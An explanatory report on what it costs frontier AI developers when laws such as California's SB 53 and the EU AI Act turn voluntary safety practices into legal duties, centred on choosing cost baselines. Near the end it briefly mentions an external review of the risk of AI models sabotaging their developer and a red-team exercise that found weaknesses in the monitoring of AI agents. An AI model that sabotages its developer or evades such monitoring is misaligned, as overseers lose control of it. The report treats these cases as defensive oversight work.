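# The Added Cost of Making Frontier AI Developers' Voluntary Safety Practices Mandatory

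## What developers already do and what laws now require

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. The Brookings commentary *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that California's law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Since 2023 most of these companies have written safety policies and tested their models for dangerous abilities, and for most of that time no statute required them to do either. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now made many of the same practices mandatory. How much this adds to what developers would have spent anyway is disputed, and much of the American debate over AI safety law depends on the answer.

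Legislators identify the most capable models by the number of arithmetical operations used to train them, which is a rough guide to capability. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws). A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the act's duties apply only to large frontier developers. Those with less revenue mainly have to publish some basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. The compute threshold in the American bills goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and industry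 rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

### The voluntary practices

The central practice is the safety framework, a document in which a developer names the severe risks it tests for and says what it will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Staff try to find out whether a model could, for example, give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon or break into a computer network unaided. They often turn the model's safeguards off for these tests to see the worst it could do.

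When developers release a model, they usually publish a report, often called a "system card" or "model card", that describes the model's abilities and limits and summarises the test results. Anthropic (2025) says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have taken approaches similar to its own framework and system cards.

Developers give independent evaluators and government bodies early access to models so they can do some of the testing. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, now has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess models before their public release.

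Developers also protect their model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so developers limit which employees can access them and defend the systems that hold them against outside attackers.

Incident handling is the least settled of the practices. Developers look for misuse, security breaches and unexpected model behaviour, and they fix what they find, but whom they tell varies. Legal duties have not fully resolved this. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, records that OpenAI did not report the May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the European reporting duty may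 be part of the reason.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments (public promises about safety that no statute requires) at the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month. OpenAI followed with its own framework in December and Google DeepMind with one in May 2024.

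That May, at an international summit in South Korea, companies also signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which now have 20 signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. But neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments carried a penalty, and each company set its own thresholds.

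Legislators therefore had a template when they began drafting. CSIS compared nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a model law that Anthropic proposed. All nine call for a safety framework, its publication in some form, an assessment of each model's risks and measures to reduce them. They agree less on other points. Every document except Anthropic's proposal covers protection of model weights, and even the state bills differ on whether developers must bring in outside evaluators.

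### The laws

Four laws now apply to frontier developers or will within weeks. The table is based on a summary by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Law | Dates | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
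| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Binding since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; the safety duties fall on those that train with more than 10^25 operations, with some exceptions |

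New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Her memorandum, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), said the original would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the state "neatly into alignment with California", according to *The new frontier* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois came last. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported. The act's most distinctive requirement, a yearly audit, takes effect a year after the rest.

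The European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act against model providers took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026; Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). That year the EU postponed only the Act's rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code of Practice, an approved way to show compliance. Meta has not signed it and must show compliance in other ways.

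The American half of the table could change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI firms, and let Washington block models it judged unsafe. Complying with it might not be cheaper for developers than complying with the state laws.

### The claim that the laws codify existing practice

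Codifying a practice means legally requiring something people already do voluntarily. Supporters of the California bills have argued for years that the bills only codify existing practice, and they first made this argument about a different bill.

That bill was SB 1047, introduced in 2024 by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, which would have required safety testing of models that cost more than $100 million to train. As the bill neared a floor vote, Wiener described it as "simply requiring these labs to perform the safety testing" that they had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform", according to *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. An earlier staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly on the ground that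 its risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement".

This was a fair description of the testing rules but not of the whole bill. The version before the committee in June 2024 would also have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely and, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. A first violation could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on building the model, labour excluded, and later ones up to 30%. All this went well beyond the White House and Seoul commitments. Wiener softened the bill over the summer, dropping the new state oversight division and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe had happened. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it in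 September and asked a group of experts for recommendations, which became the basis for SB 53.

Wiener's office made the claim again for SB 53 in a September 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. It said that companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety protocols, and that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments" to put every company on the same footing. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, writing that its requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Both had a stake in the claim, since Wiener wanted Newsom to sign the bill and Anthropic stood to gain if its rivals also had to pay for safety work.

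Still, the claim fits SB 53 much better than it fitted SB 1047, because legislators cut SB 53 back. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists many amendments made "to address opposition concerns". The legislature removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. It raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also replaced public disclosure of developers' assessments of the risks from their own internal use of models with confidential summaries. CSIS finds this pattern across the states, where the heavier bills failed and the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If the added cost of these laws turns out to be small, lobbying will be part of the reason. Even after the cuts, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both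 industry associations, were on record against the bill that September, although the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the last changes.

Observers with no part in the fight have mostly accepted the claim in a weaker form. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point, partly because it holds developers to safety commitments. Brookings judges that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow". Anthropic wrote "follow", and the difference matters for cost. A legal duty to follow a practice adds almost no cost if a company already follows it, but could be expensive if the company only claims to. The legislature seems to have had this gap in mind. The act's findings state that the major developers have already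 made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", so the act requires something new of a company whose reporting falls short.

### Why the size of the cost matters

The Trump administration has made winning the AI race, above all against China, the aim of its AI policy, and it regards regulation as an obstacle. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and raised the possibility of withholding federal money from states with onerous ones. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, summarizes the order's reasoning as being that excessive state regulation will thwart innovation and leave companies, especially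 start-ups, to cope with 50 different regimes. Frazier and Thierer argue more sharply in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are pushing "costly regulations" that will hobble the country's effort to lead the world in AI.

A safety rule can take a developer's money, its engineers' time and perhaps some weeks before a release, and a foreign rival that gives up none of these gains ground. But the rule has this effect only if it takes something the developer would otherwise have used to compete. Money the developer would have spent on its testing team anyway does not count. The argument that costly safety rules help foreign rivals therefore requires the added cost to be substantial, and a high total cost of compliance does not show that it is.

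The compute and revenue thresholds in the state laws that passed spare start-ups nearly all of the burden. This largely addresses the computer scientist Andrew Ng's objection to SB 1047, that start-ups should be writing code, not hiring lawyers and auditors. Brookings notes, however, that some venture investors worry the same expectations will reach their smaller companies indirectly. The European duties bind any company that offers a sufficiently large model in the EU, including developers based in China.

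A small added cost would weaken the competitiveness argument, but it is hard to see what the public gains from a law that obliges companies to do only what they already do. Anthropic's answer is that without a law, competitive pressure would give developers growing reasons to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. That may well be right, but it weakens the claim that the law is cheap. Spending that a company would otherwise have cut is a cost of the law, so SB 53 costs more if it prevents more backsliding.

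### Gross cost and added cost

"The cost" of such a law can mean two things. The gross cost is the full cost of everything the law requires, including what developers already do. It covers the salaries of all safety testers, even those hired years before the law passed.

The added cost of a law, which economists call its marginal or incremental cost, is the gross cost of the required practices, minus the cost of what developers would have done anyway, plus any cost that comes from making the practices legally binding. The last part is easy to overlook. For example, a company that has always published a system card may start paying lawyers to review every line once a misleading sentence can bring a fine, which would make the card more expensive to produce even if its text stayed the same.

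The gross cost of a legal duty and the cost it adds can differ greatly, depending on the company. For a developer that already has a mature safety framework and a large testing team, such as Anthropic, a law requiring both may add little more than the cost of legal review and some paperwork. For a rival that has only recently crossed the compute threshold and has neither, nor plans for either, the added cost would equal the full gross cost.

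Gross cost is easier to estimate than added cost because it requires only a reading of the law and some prices. Estimating added cost also requires a baseline, which is a description of what developers would have done without the law. Nobody can observe that baseline, so two careful analysts can use the same statute and the same prices and still reach very different figures.

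## Choosing what to compare the law with

People who argue about the cost of frontier AI laws use five different baselines and rarely say which one they mean. They may be comparing a law with a world in which developers do nothing about safety, with what developers have promised, with what they do now, with what they would probably do in later years, or with what other laws already require. Each comparison is useful for a different question, and it is misleading to quote the answer to one question as the answer to another.

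### Five possible baselines

Comparing the law with no safety practices gives the gross cost. A company that has just crossed the compute threshold, with no safety staff and no plans to hire any, needs this figure for its budget. It also lets an analyst compare the costs of two laws without knowing what companies already do. But it nearly always overstates what a law costs the whole industry, since most developers already do part of the work.

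The easiest baseline to build is what companies have promised to do, because they publish their promises. SB 53 appears to add almost no cost when compared with the White House and Seoul commitments. Senator Wiener's office made roughly this comparison when it said the bill codified voluntary commitments. The comparison fairly tests whether a law requires anything companies have not already accepted in principle, but it is a poor guide to cost, because some companies may do less than they promised and others more.

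A company that has told the public it tests every model still has to hire the testers, and the money will come out of something else. Some people will defend this baseline as fair, because perhaps such a company should not get to present the cost of testing as a burden that legislators imposed. That is a reasonable view about who deserves the blame for the cost, but it doesn't remove the cost.

The current-practice baseline assumes that developers would keep doing what they do today. An analyst can check it against evidence, and it may be the best choice for a law's first year, but it becomes doubtful over a longer period. *Baselines*, a short guide from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that the Department of Labor ran into this problem in 2010, when it proposed lowering miners' exposure to coal dust. The department assumed that the number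 of citations for violations would stay at the previous year's level, but it offered no evidence that the year was typical and did not look for a trend. A single year would be an even weaker guide to AI developers, whose first safety frameworks date from 2023.

Current practice can also include some of the law's own effects, because companies often begin to comply before a rule takes effect. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, warned that mixing this early compliance with the effects of an agency's decision can mislead, and wanted analysts to separate the two. Suppose a developer hired ten testers in the autumn of 2025 because SB 53 was about to take effect. An analyst relying on a 2026 survey would count them as existing practice and leave their salaries out of the law's cost. The analyst could instead use practice from before the bill looked likely to pass, but would then miss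 whatever the developer would have added since without the law.

A projected baseline is meant to address both problems by forecasting what developers would do without the law in each later year. If they would have cut back on testing, the law costs more than a comparison with today's practice would show. If they would have expanded it, the law costs less. But nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened without the law, so an analyst can get almost any result from this baseline. In a 1997 study of the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assumed that without the act six American metropolitan areas would have had worse air than Bombay and one would have had worse air than Delhi. On that assumption, it put the benefits of its clean-air rules at between $6 trillion and $50 trillion. The Mercatus Center thinks the real figure was "undoubtedly much lower", since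 some of the improvement may have had other causes. An analyst who assumes that developers would stop testing altogether without a law will likewise find that the law has very high costs and very large benefits.

The last candidate is what other laws already require. If California already makes a company publish a safety framework, a New York law requiring the same thing adds little cost, and a New York legislator considering the law needs to know that. But analysts go wrong when they apply this comparison to every law in turn. If four laws are similar, each seems to add almost no cost because the other three already require the practice, so the four estimates add up to almost nothing even if the laws together have changed a great deal.

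### American guidance

American federal agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of their major regulations, and their manual for this is Circular A-4. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued it in September 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to ordinary final rules only from January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and bring back the old one, in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), so the 2003 version is in force.

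Both versions are instructions to federal agencies, so neither applied to California, New York or Illinois. An agency writing rules under a future federal AI law would normally have to follow the version in force.

The two versions agree on the main points about baselines. Under the 2003 text, as the Mercatus Center summarises it, an agency should consider how the market will evolve, how outside factors will change, what other regulations are coming and how far companies comply with existing ones. OMB added a warning that an agency that assumes technology will stand still, when it probably will not, will "over-state both the benefits and costs" of its rule. In AI testing, if better software makes evaluations cheaper, developers will probably run more of them without any law, and each evaluation that a law does add will cost less.

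OMB's revised *Circular No. A-4* (2023) changed the baseline to "an analytically reasonable forecast of the way the world would look" without the regulation. An agency could still use current practice as its baseline, but it had to justify forecasting that the future would resemble the present.

Neither list of factors names voluntary safety work, but the forecast covers it. In an example from the Mercatus guide, an accident at one industrial plant may lead other companies to review their own plants and make changes. An agency that later regulates such plants should include those changes in the baseline and count neither their costs nor their benefits as effects of its rule. Likewise, safety work that AI developers adopted voluntarily belongs in the baseline.

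Sometimes nothing remains after this subtraction. In 2012 the EPA set greenhouse gas standards for new coal-fired power plants and reported that the rule would have no costs or benefits, because it expected nobody to build such a plant during the period it studied. The Mercatus Center praised the analysis but asked why the agency was regulating at all. The EPA's reason was that the rule would do good if circumstances changed. People who think a frontier AI law merely codifies existing practice could justify it in the same way.

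The 2023 revision went further than the 2003 text on two matters that bear on voluntary commitments. The first was how to analyse a binding rule when the agency has already issued non-binding guidance on the same subject. OMB told agencies to compare the rule mainly with a world in which the guidance had never existed, and to add a second comparison with the world as it stood after the guidance. Part of its reason was that companies' future behaviour "may not match what is observed" when the agency does its analysis. The parallel with the Seoul commitments is loose, because those came from companies and guidance comes from a government. But in both cases companies are following a norm they are free to drop, and a binding requirement would take that freedom away.

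OMB also said that an agency may use several baselines but has to compare costs with benefits measured from the same one. If the introduction to a rule suggests large effects and the analysis finds minimal ones, OMB noted, the two may be using different baselines. Supporters of frontier AI laws are prone to this mistake. The claim that a law will cost almost nothing because developers already comply uses current practice as the baseline, while the claim that it will prevent dangerous backsliding uses a projected baseline in which practice gets worse. Either claim may be true, but a supporter who makes both is comparing costs and benefits measured from different baselines.

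The revocation removed this more detailed advice, but the 2003 text still recommends using more than one baseline when the future is uncertain. The Department of Transportation did so in 2011, when it proposed requiring electronic recorders in certain trucks and buses. It did not yet know the final form of a companion regulation it was considering at about the same time, so it built three baselines. In the first, it adjusted the existing level of violations for inflation, for a decline in violations that had begun before the mandate, and for a decline in crashes. The other two reflected different versions of the companion regulation. The department then calculated the net benefits of three options against each baseline, producing nine results.

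Option 1 came out best under all three baselines. The Mercatus Center reasonably cites this comparison as good practice, since the department could choose an option without first settling which baseline was right. For a frontier AI law, whether the added cost is small enough to ignore could well depend on the baseline. If it does, readers need to see which baseline the analyst chose.

Several baselines are useful not only because the future is uncertain, but also because people disagree about it in ways that data will not settle soon. A developer may regard its testing programme as a choice it is free to reverse, while its critics regard the programme as something it owes the public, so the two will describe the world without a law differently. An analysis that includes both descriptions has a better chance of persuading both sides. Analysts may also be biased. They can make a law look cheap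 by forecasting that developers would have done everything anyway, or ruinous by forecasting that they would have done nothing. Publishing high, middle and low forecasts side by side makes this bias much harder to hide. Some economists call such forecasts "dynamic" baselines, to stress that they describe a changing world. A forecast that nothing will change also needs to be justified.

Agencies have still often handled baselines badly. The Mercatus Center graded the analyses behind major federal regulations from 2008 to 2010, and the average score on the baseline question was 2.4 out of 5. Of 72 rules, 15 scored one, meaning the agency asserted a baseline without evidence, and four scored zero. Robinson, who has worked on such analyses for over 40 years, also finds that agencies often ignore the circular's requirements. She thinks training, data and money matter more than the wording of the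 guidance.

The baseline now also affects which federal rules can go ahead. Under the executive order that restored the 2003 text, an agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten others for repeal and offset the new rule's incremental cost. The order also directs the OMB director to exempt rules that impose minimal costs on the private sector. A federal AI rule might qualify for that exemption if the agency measured its cost against what developers already do. If the agency instead assumed that developers had no safety practices, the rule would appear to impose a large new cost that had to be offset.

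### The European method

The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the manual its officials use to assess proposed laws, defines the baseline as a "no-policy-change" scenario that includes all relevant national, European and global policies. Officials may also include Commission proposals that the legislature has not yet adopted, and they may use alternative baselines to show the effect of related initiatives.

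The manual illustrates the importance of the forecast with a rule that makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient. If people drive as much as before, emissions fall by about 10%. If they would have driven 20% more even without the rule, emissions end up about 8% higher than today, because 120% of the old mileage at 90% of the old fuel use comes to 108%. The rule has then prevented emissions equal to 12% of today's total, more than the 10% in the first case, but a comparison with today would make it look like a failure. Similarly, if a law keeps AI testing level when it would otherwise have fallen, a comparison with today would show no change, even though the law is having an effect and costing money.

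For paperwork, the European Commission uses what it calls the EU Standard Cost Model. It splits the administrative cost of a legal duty into two parts. Business-as-usual costs come from activities that would continue if the duty disappeared, and administrative burdens come from activities that companies carry out only because of the duty. Most businesses would keep accounts even if no law required it, for example, but they would not all work out the calorie content of every product they sell. The model's core equation is:

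administrative cost = Σ (P × Q for new duties) − Σ (P × Q for duties removed)

P, the price, is an hourly rate multiplied by the time an activity takes. Q, the quantity, is the number of businesses multiplied by how often each performs the activity in a year. The hourly rate is gross pay plus overheads, which officials set at 25% unless they have a better figure.

In a hypothetical example, a new law requires eight developers to publish four transparency reports a year each, and each report takes 200 hours of staff time. If an hour costs €100, made up of €80 in gross pay and €20 in overheads, each report costs €20,000 and all 32 cost €640,000 a year. An official then has to estimate the business-as-usual share, which is the part developers would have spent anyway. If that share is 60%, the law adds the remaining 40%, or €256,000 a year.

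In the Commission's own example of a 60% share, a company has to report its greenhouse gas emissions under an EU regulation. National rules would have made it report carbon dioxide anyway, so only the reporting on other gases counts as a European burden. The share therefore includes what other laws require as well as what companies do by choice. An analyst of AI laws has to separate the two, because a company can stop voluntary reporting whenever it likes but can stop reporting required by another law only if that law changes.

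An earlier edition of the toolbox described obligations that codify good practice as, by definition, less burdensome. The 2025 edition's account of the model omits that sentence, so officials have to estimate the business-as-usual share each time. They still have good reason to expect a high share, and so a small burden, where a practice is actually common.

Many of the requirements in frontier AI laws go beyond paperwork. The European Commission uses the term "adjustment costs" for the cost of changing how a business operates. In its example, keeping a register of air pollution emissions is an administrative cost, while installing filters to meet an emissions limit is an adjustment cost. For an AI developer, publishing a transparency report is clearly an administrative cost and protecting model weights an adjustment cost, but dangerous-capability evaluations are harder to classify. The manual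 counts assessments that generate required information as administrative, but not product tests that a company must pass to get an authorisation or certificate. The classification matters because the Commission has promised to offset new administrative burdens by cutting old ones, but has made no such promise for adjustment costs.

Officials estimate adjustment costs in much the same way, requirement by requirement, and again subtract what businesses would have spent anyway. They can estimate this business-as-usual share by asking companies or experts, or by looking at similar organisations that the law doesn't cover. Neither method suits frontier AI well. Companies know why the question matters and may slant their answers. The laws cover nearly all the large developers, and the small ones they leave out are a poor comparison.

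Officials using the Standard Cost Model also assume that everyone will comply fully with the new law. This is sensible when estimating costs under the law, since a widely ignored law would otherwise look cheap. But it would be a mistake to assume that companies would keep all their voluntary commitments without the law, because they do not always do what they have promised.

According to a footnote in the toolbox, some costs become business as usual as companies absorb them into their standard practices. This will make the comparison harder as frontier AI laws age. An analyst who looks at developers five years after a law took effect may find that they would keep most of the practices without it. The law may be costing them little by then, but partly because they have already paid to build the teams and habits it required.

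### The formula

The American and European approaches lead to the same calculation, which an analyst can do clause by clause for each developer and each year:

added cost = Σ max(0, required level − baseline level) × unit cost + cost of legal status

The required level is how much of an activity a clause mandates, such as the number of evaluations, and the baseline level is how much the developer would have done anyway. The unit cost is the price of one more unit. The sum covers all the clauses, and the last term is the cost of making the practices legally binding. If every baseline level is set to zero, the sum is the gross cost of the required activities.

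The "max(0, …)" means a gap is never less than zero. A developer that does more than a clause requires gets no credit for the excess, because extra security staff do not make up for a missing report, and the law is not the reason the developer hired them.

In an invented example, a law with three clauses requires a developer to run four model evaluations a year at $5 million each, fill 12 security posts at $1 million each including equipment, and produce four transparency reports at $1.5 million each. The cost of legal status is $2 million a year whatever the baseline.

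| | Law requires | No practice | Practice today | Projected practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations, $5m each | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Security posts, $1m each | 12 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Transparency reports, $1.5m each | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cost of closing the gaps | | $38m | $3m | $18m |
| Cost of legal status | | $2m | $2m | $2m |
| **Added cost per year** | | **$40m** | **$5m** | **$20m** |

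All three columns use the same statute and prices. If the developer would otherwise do nothing, the law costs $40 million a year. If it would otherwise continue its current practices, the law adds only two reports, for $3 million, and $2 million in legal costs, for a total of $5 million. If competition would otherwise lead it to halve its evaluations, cut two of the 12 required security posts and stop publishing reports, closing those gaps costs $10 million, $2 million and $6 million, and the total with legal costs is $20 million.

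If the developer had also promised everything the law requires, measuring the law against those promises would show an added cost of only $2 million, for legal status. An analyst would get the same figure by a different mistake if they let the three surplus security posts offset the missing reports.

The benefits change along with the costs. At $5 million, the law adds two transparency reports a year. At $20 million, it adds two evaluations, two security posts and four reports. A supporter who quotes the $5 million figure cannot also credit the law with saving the evaluations, because that figure assumes they would continue without it.

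Applying the formula to the average developer saves time but can hide the whole cost. Suppose one developer runs eight evaluations a year, another runs none, and the law requires four. The average is four, so the gap appears to be zero, but the second developer has to add four evaluations, at a cost of $20 million. Averages hide the most cost when practice varies widely between companies, which is also when a law requires the most change.

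The formula treats every unit as costing the same, which is only roughly true. A company's first evaluation is likely to cost more than its fifth, because the company has to hire a team and build the tools. The analyst should use a higher unit cost for a newcomer or add a separate setup cost.

### The dispute over the cost of the EU AI Act

In 2021 the proposed EU AI Act set off a public dispute over these choices. The dispute concerned the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that grades students, not the later duties for general-purpose models. A study supporting the Commission's impact assessment, by the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, estimated that complying with the rules would add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system.

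The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, then published a far more alarming estimate. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and predicted that the Act would reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. CEPS replied that September in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It reconstructed the calculation and found that the Center had probably multiplied the 17% by a high estimate of all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025. If so, the €31 billion total implies investment of about €182 billion over the five years.

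This got the scope wrong, because most of the Act's costs fall on high-risk systems, which the study took to be 10% of all AI systems (the Commission's own range was 5% to 15%). It also used the wrong baseline. The 17% applied only to a company that met none of the requirements in the normal course of business, and CEPS thought it safe to assume that companies already met some of them, such as making sure their systems were accurate.

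The two errors multiply, so readers can see how much each contributes. CEPS's reply gives no average business-as-usual share, and the 50% in this table is purely illustrative.

| Correction | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| None | €31 billion |
| Baseline only (companies already meet half the requirements) | €15.5 billion |
| Scope only (10% of systems) | €3.1 billion |
| Both | About €1.6 billion |

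Correcting the scope divides the figure by ten. Correcting the baseline divides it by two if companies already meet half the requirements, and by five if they already meet 80%. The baseline error would match the scope error only if companies already met 90% of the Act's requirements, which seems unlikely for the whole range of European businesses, so most of the exaggeration came from scope. These ratios are a safer way to compare the errors than the billions each correction removes, because those amounts depend on which correction comes first.

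The corrected figures are also rough, because the calculation assumes that 10% of systems account for 10% of spending. Systems used in hospitals or critical infrastructure may well cost more than average. If that 10% of systems accounted for 20% of spending, correcting for scope alone would leave €6.2 billion. CEPS was defending its own study, but it accepted that researchers could reasonably challenge the 10% and that the true costs might be higher or lower than its estimate.

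For the frontier AI laws, by contrast, the baseline is probably a larger source of error than the scope. The compute and revenue thresholds make it fairly clear which companies the laws cover, so an analyst is unlikely to get the scope wrong by a factor of ten. Those companies also do far more of what the laws require than the average European business did in 2021, so ignoring their existing practices would distort the estimate more. An analyst could still easily make a smaller scope error by counting a developer's whole safety budget as a cost of the law, including research that no clause mentions.

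The Center made a similar error about sectors. It counted about 35% of sectors by value, or some €3.4 trillion of activity, as high-risk under the Act. CEPS pointed out that the Act does not classify whole sectors this way. In education, it covers only systems that assess students or decide who gets access to education, so it would not cover a school's timetabling software.

The Center also treated CEPS's support study and the Commission's impact assessment as the same document. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, an analysis of the Act's costs to individual organisations, noted that the Commission had drawn on the study but left out some categories of cost. The two documents therefore present the law's costs differently, and anyone quoting a figure needs to know which one it came from.

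The best-known figure for small companies is also wrong. Mueller warned that a business with a turnover of €10 million could face compliance costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. CEPS had estimated that an entirely new quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company controls how it builds and checks its products, would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and another €71,400 a year to maintain. The €400,000 appears to be the top of the set-up range plus one year's maintenance, which comes to €401,400.

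Only a company with no quality management system would pay the whole €400,000, and the duty to have one falls on companies that provide high-risk systems, not on those that merely use them. The added cost is much lower for a provider that already has a quality management system, and each new product also costs less once the system exists. A provider starting from nothing would pay more than €400,000 over five years, because maintenance would cost €357,000 and bring the total to between €550,000 and €687,000.

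## Finding out what developers actually do

Both the current-practice baseline and the projected baseline start from a record of what each developer does now. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the developers themselves, and much of it describes what they intend to do. Before subtracting the cost of existing practices from the cost of a law, an analyst therefore has to assess how strong the evidence is for each practice.

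### Four levels of evidence

The weakest evidence is a promise, a public statement that the company will do something. The Seoul commitments are promises, and so is much of a safety framework. A practice reaches the documented level when the company has published a description detailed enough to show, for example, which tests it runs, on which models and how often. It reaches the carried-out level when there is evidence of a particular instance, such as a system card with the results of biological-weapons tests on a named model. It reaches the confirmed level when someone outside the company has checked it using information that isn't public.

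Most of the cost of a safety practice comes from carrying it out. A few employees can write a testing procedure in weeks, but running the tests on every new model takes a standing team and a lot of computing. An analyst who knows only that a company has a written procedure therefore knows little about how much of a law's cost the company already bears.

Practices do not have to pass through the levels in order. Companies do things they have never promised or described, especially in security. Evidence that a company carried out a practice usually comes from the company itself. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute cannot check individual claims, so it assumes that official company reports are truthful, and it calls this a significant limitation.

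Outside confirmation of what developers do is rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, attributes this partly to how recent most frameworks are, how little information is public and the lack of standardised external audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessments as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. When developers granted more, they could heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The assessments were one-off checks, mostly of models and seldom of how companies make decisions.

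Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. They think current audits reach the lowest level, AAL-1, at best. At the highest, AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but such audits are not yet feasible. Several of the researchers work for organisations that could carry out audits, so they have an interest in arguing for more, but their description of current practice is close to the international report's.

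METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. METR published a review of a similar report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. That month it also reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic was already paying for monitoring, so a law requiring it would have added little to the company's costs, though a law requiring monitoring to withstand this kind of attack would have added more.

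A developer has many models at any time, including research models that never leave the company and versions for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of the best-known model can miss a riskier one elsewhere. Good evidence that a company tests its flagship therefore doesn't show that it tests every model a law covers.

### What developers have written down

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that month, records which of nine elements each framework contains. All 12 covered accountability, deployment safeguards and how the company would update the framework, and 11 covered the protection of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection, and nine addressed how often the company would test its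 models. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven addressed how to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

These counts leave out companies that published nothing, including several that had promised a framework at Seoul. They also show only that a company covered a subject, however briefly.

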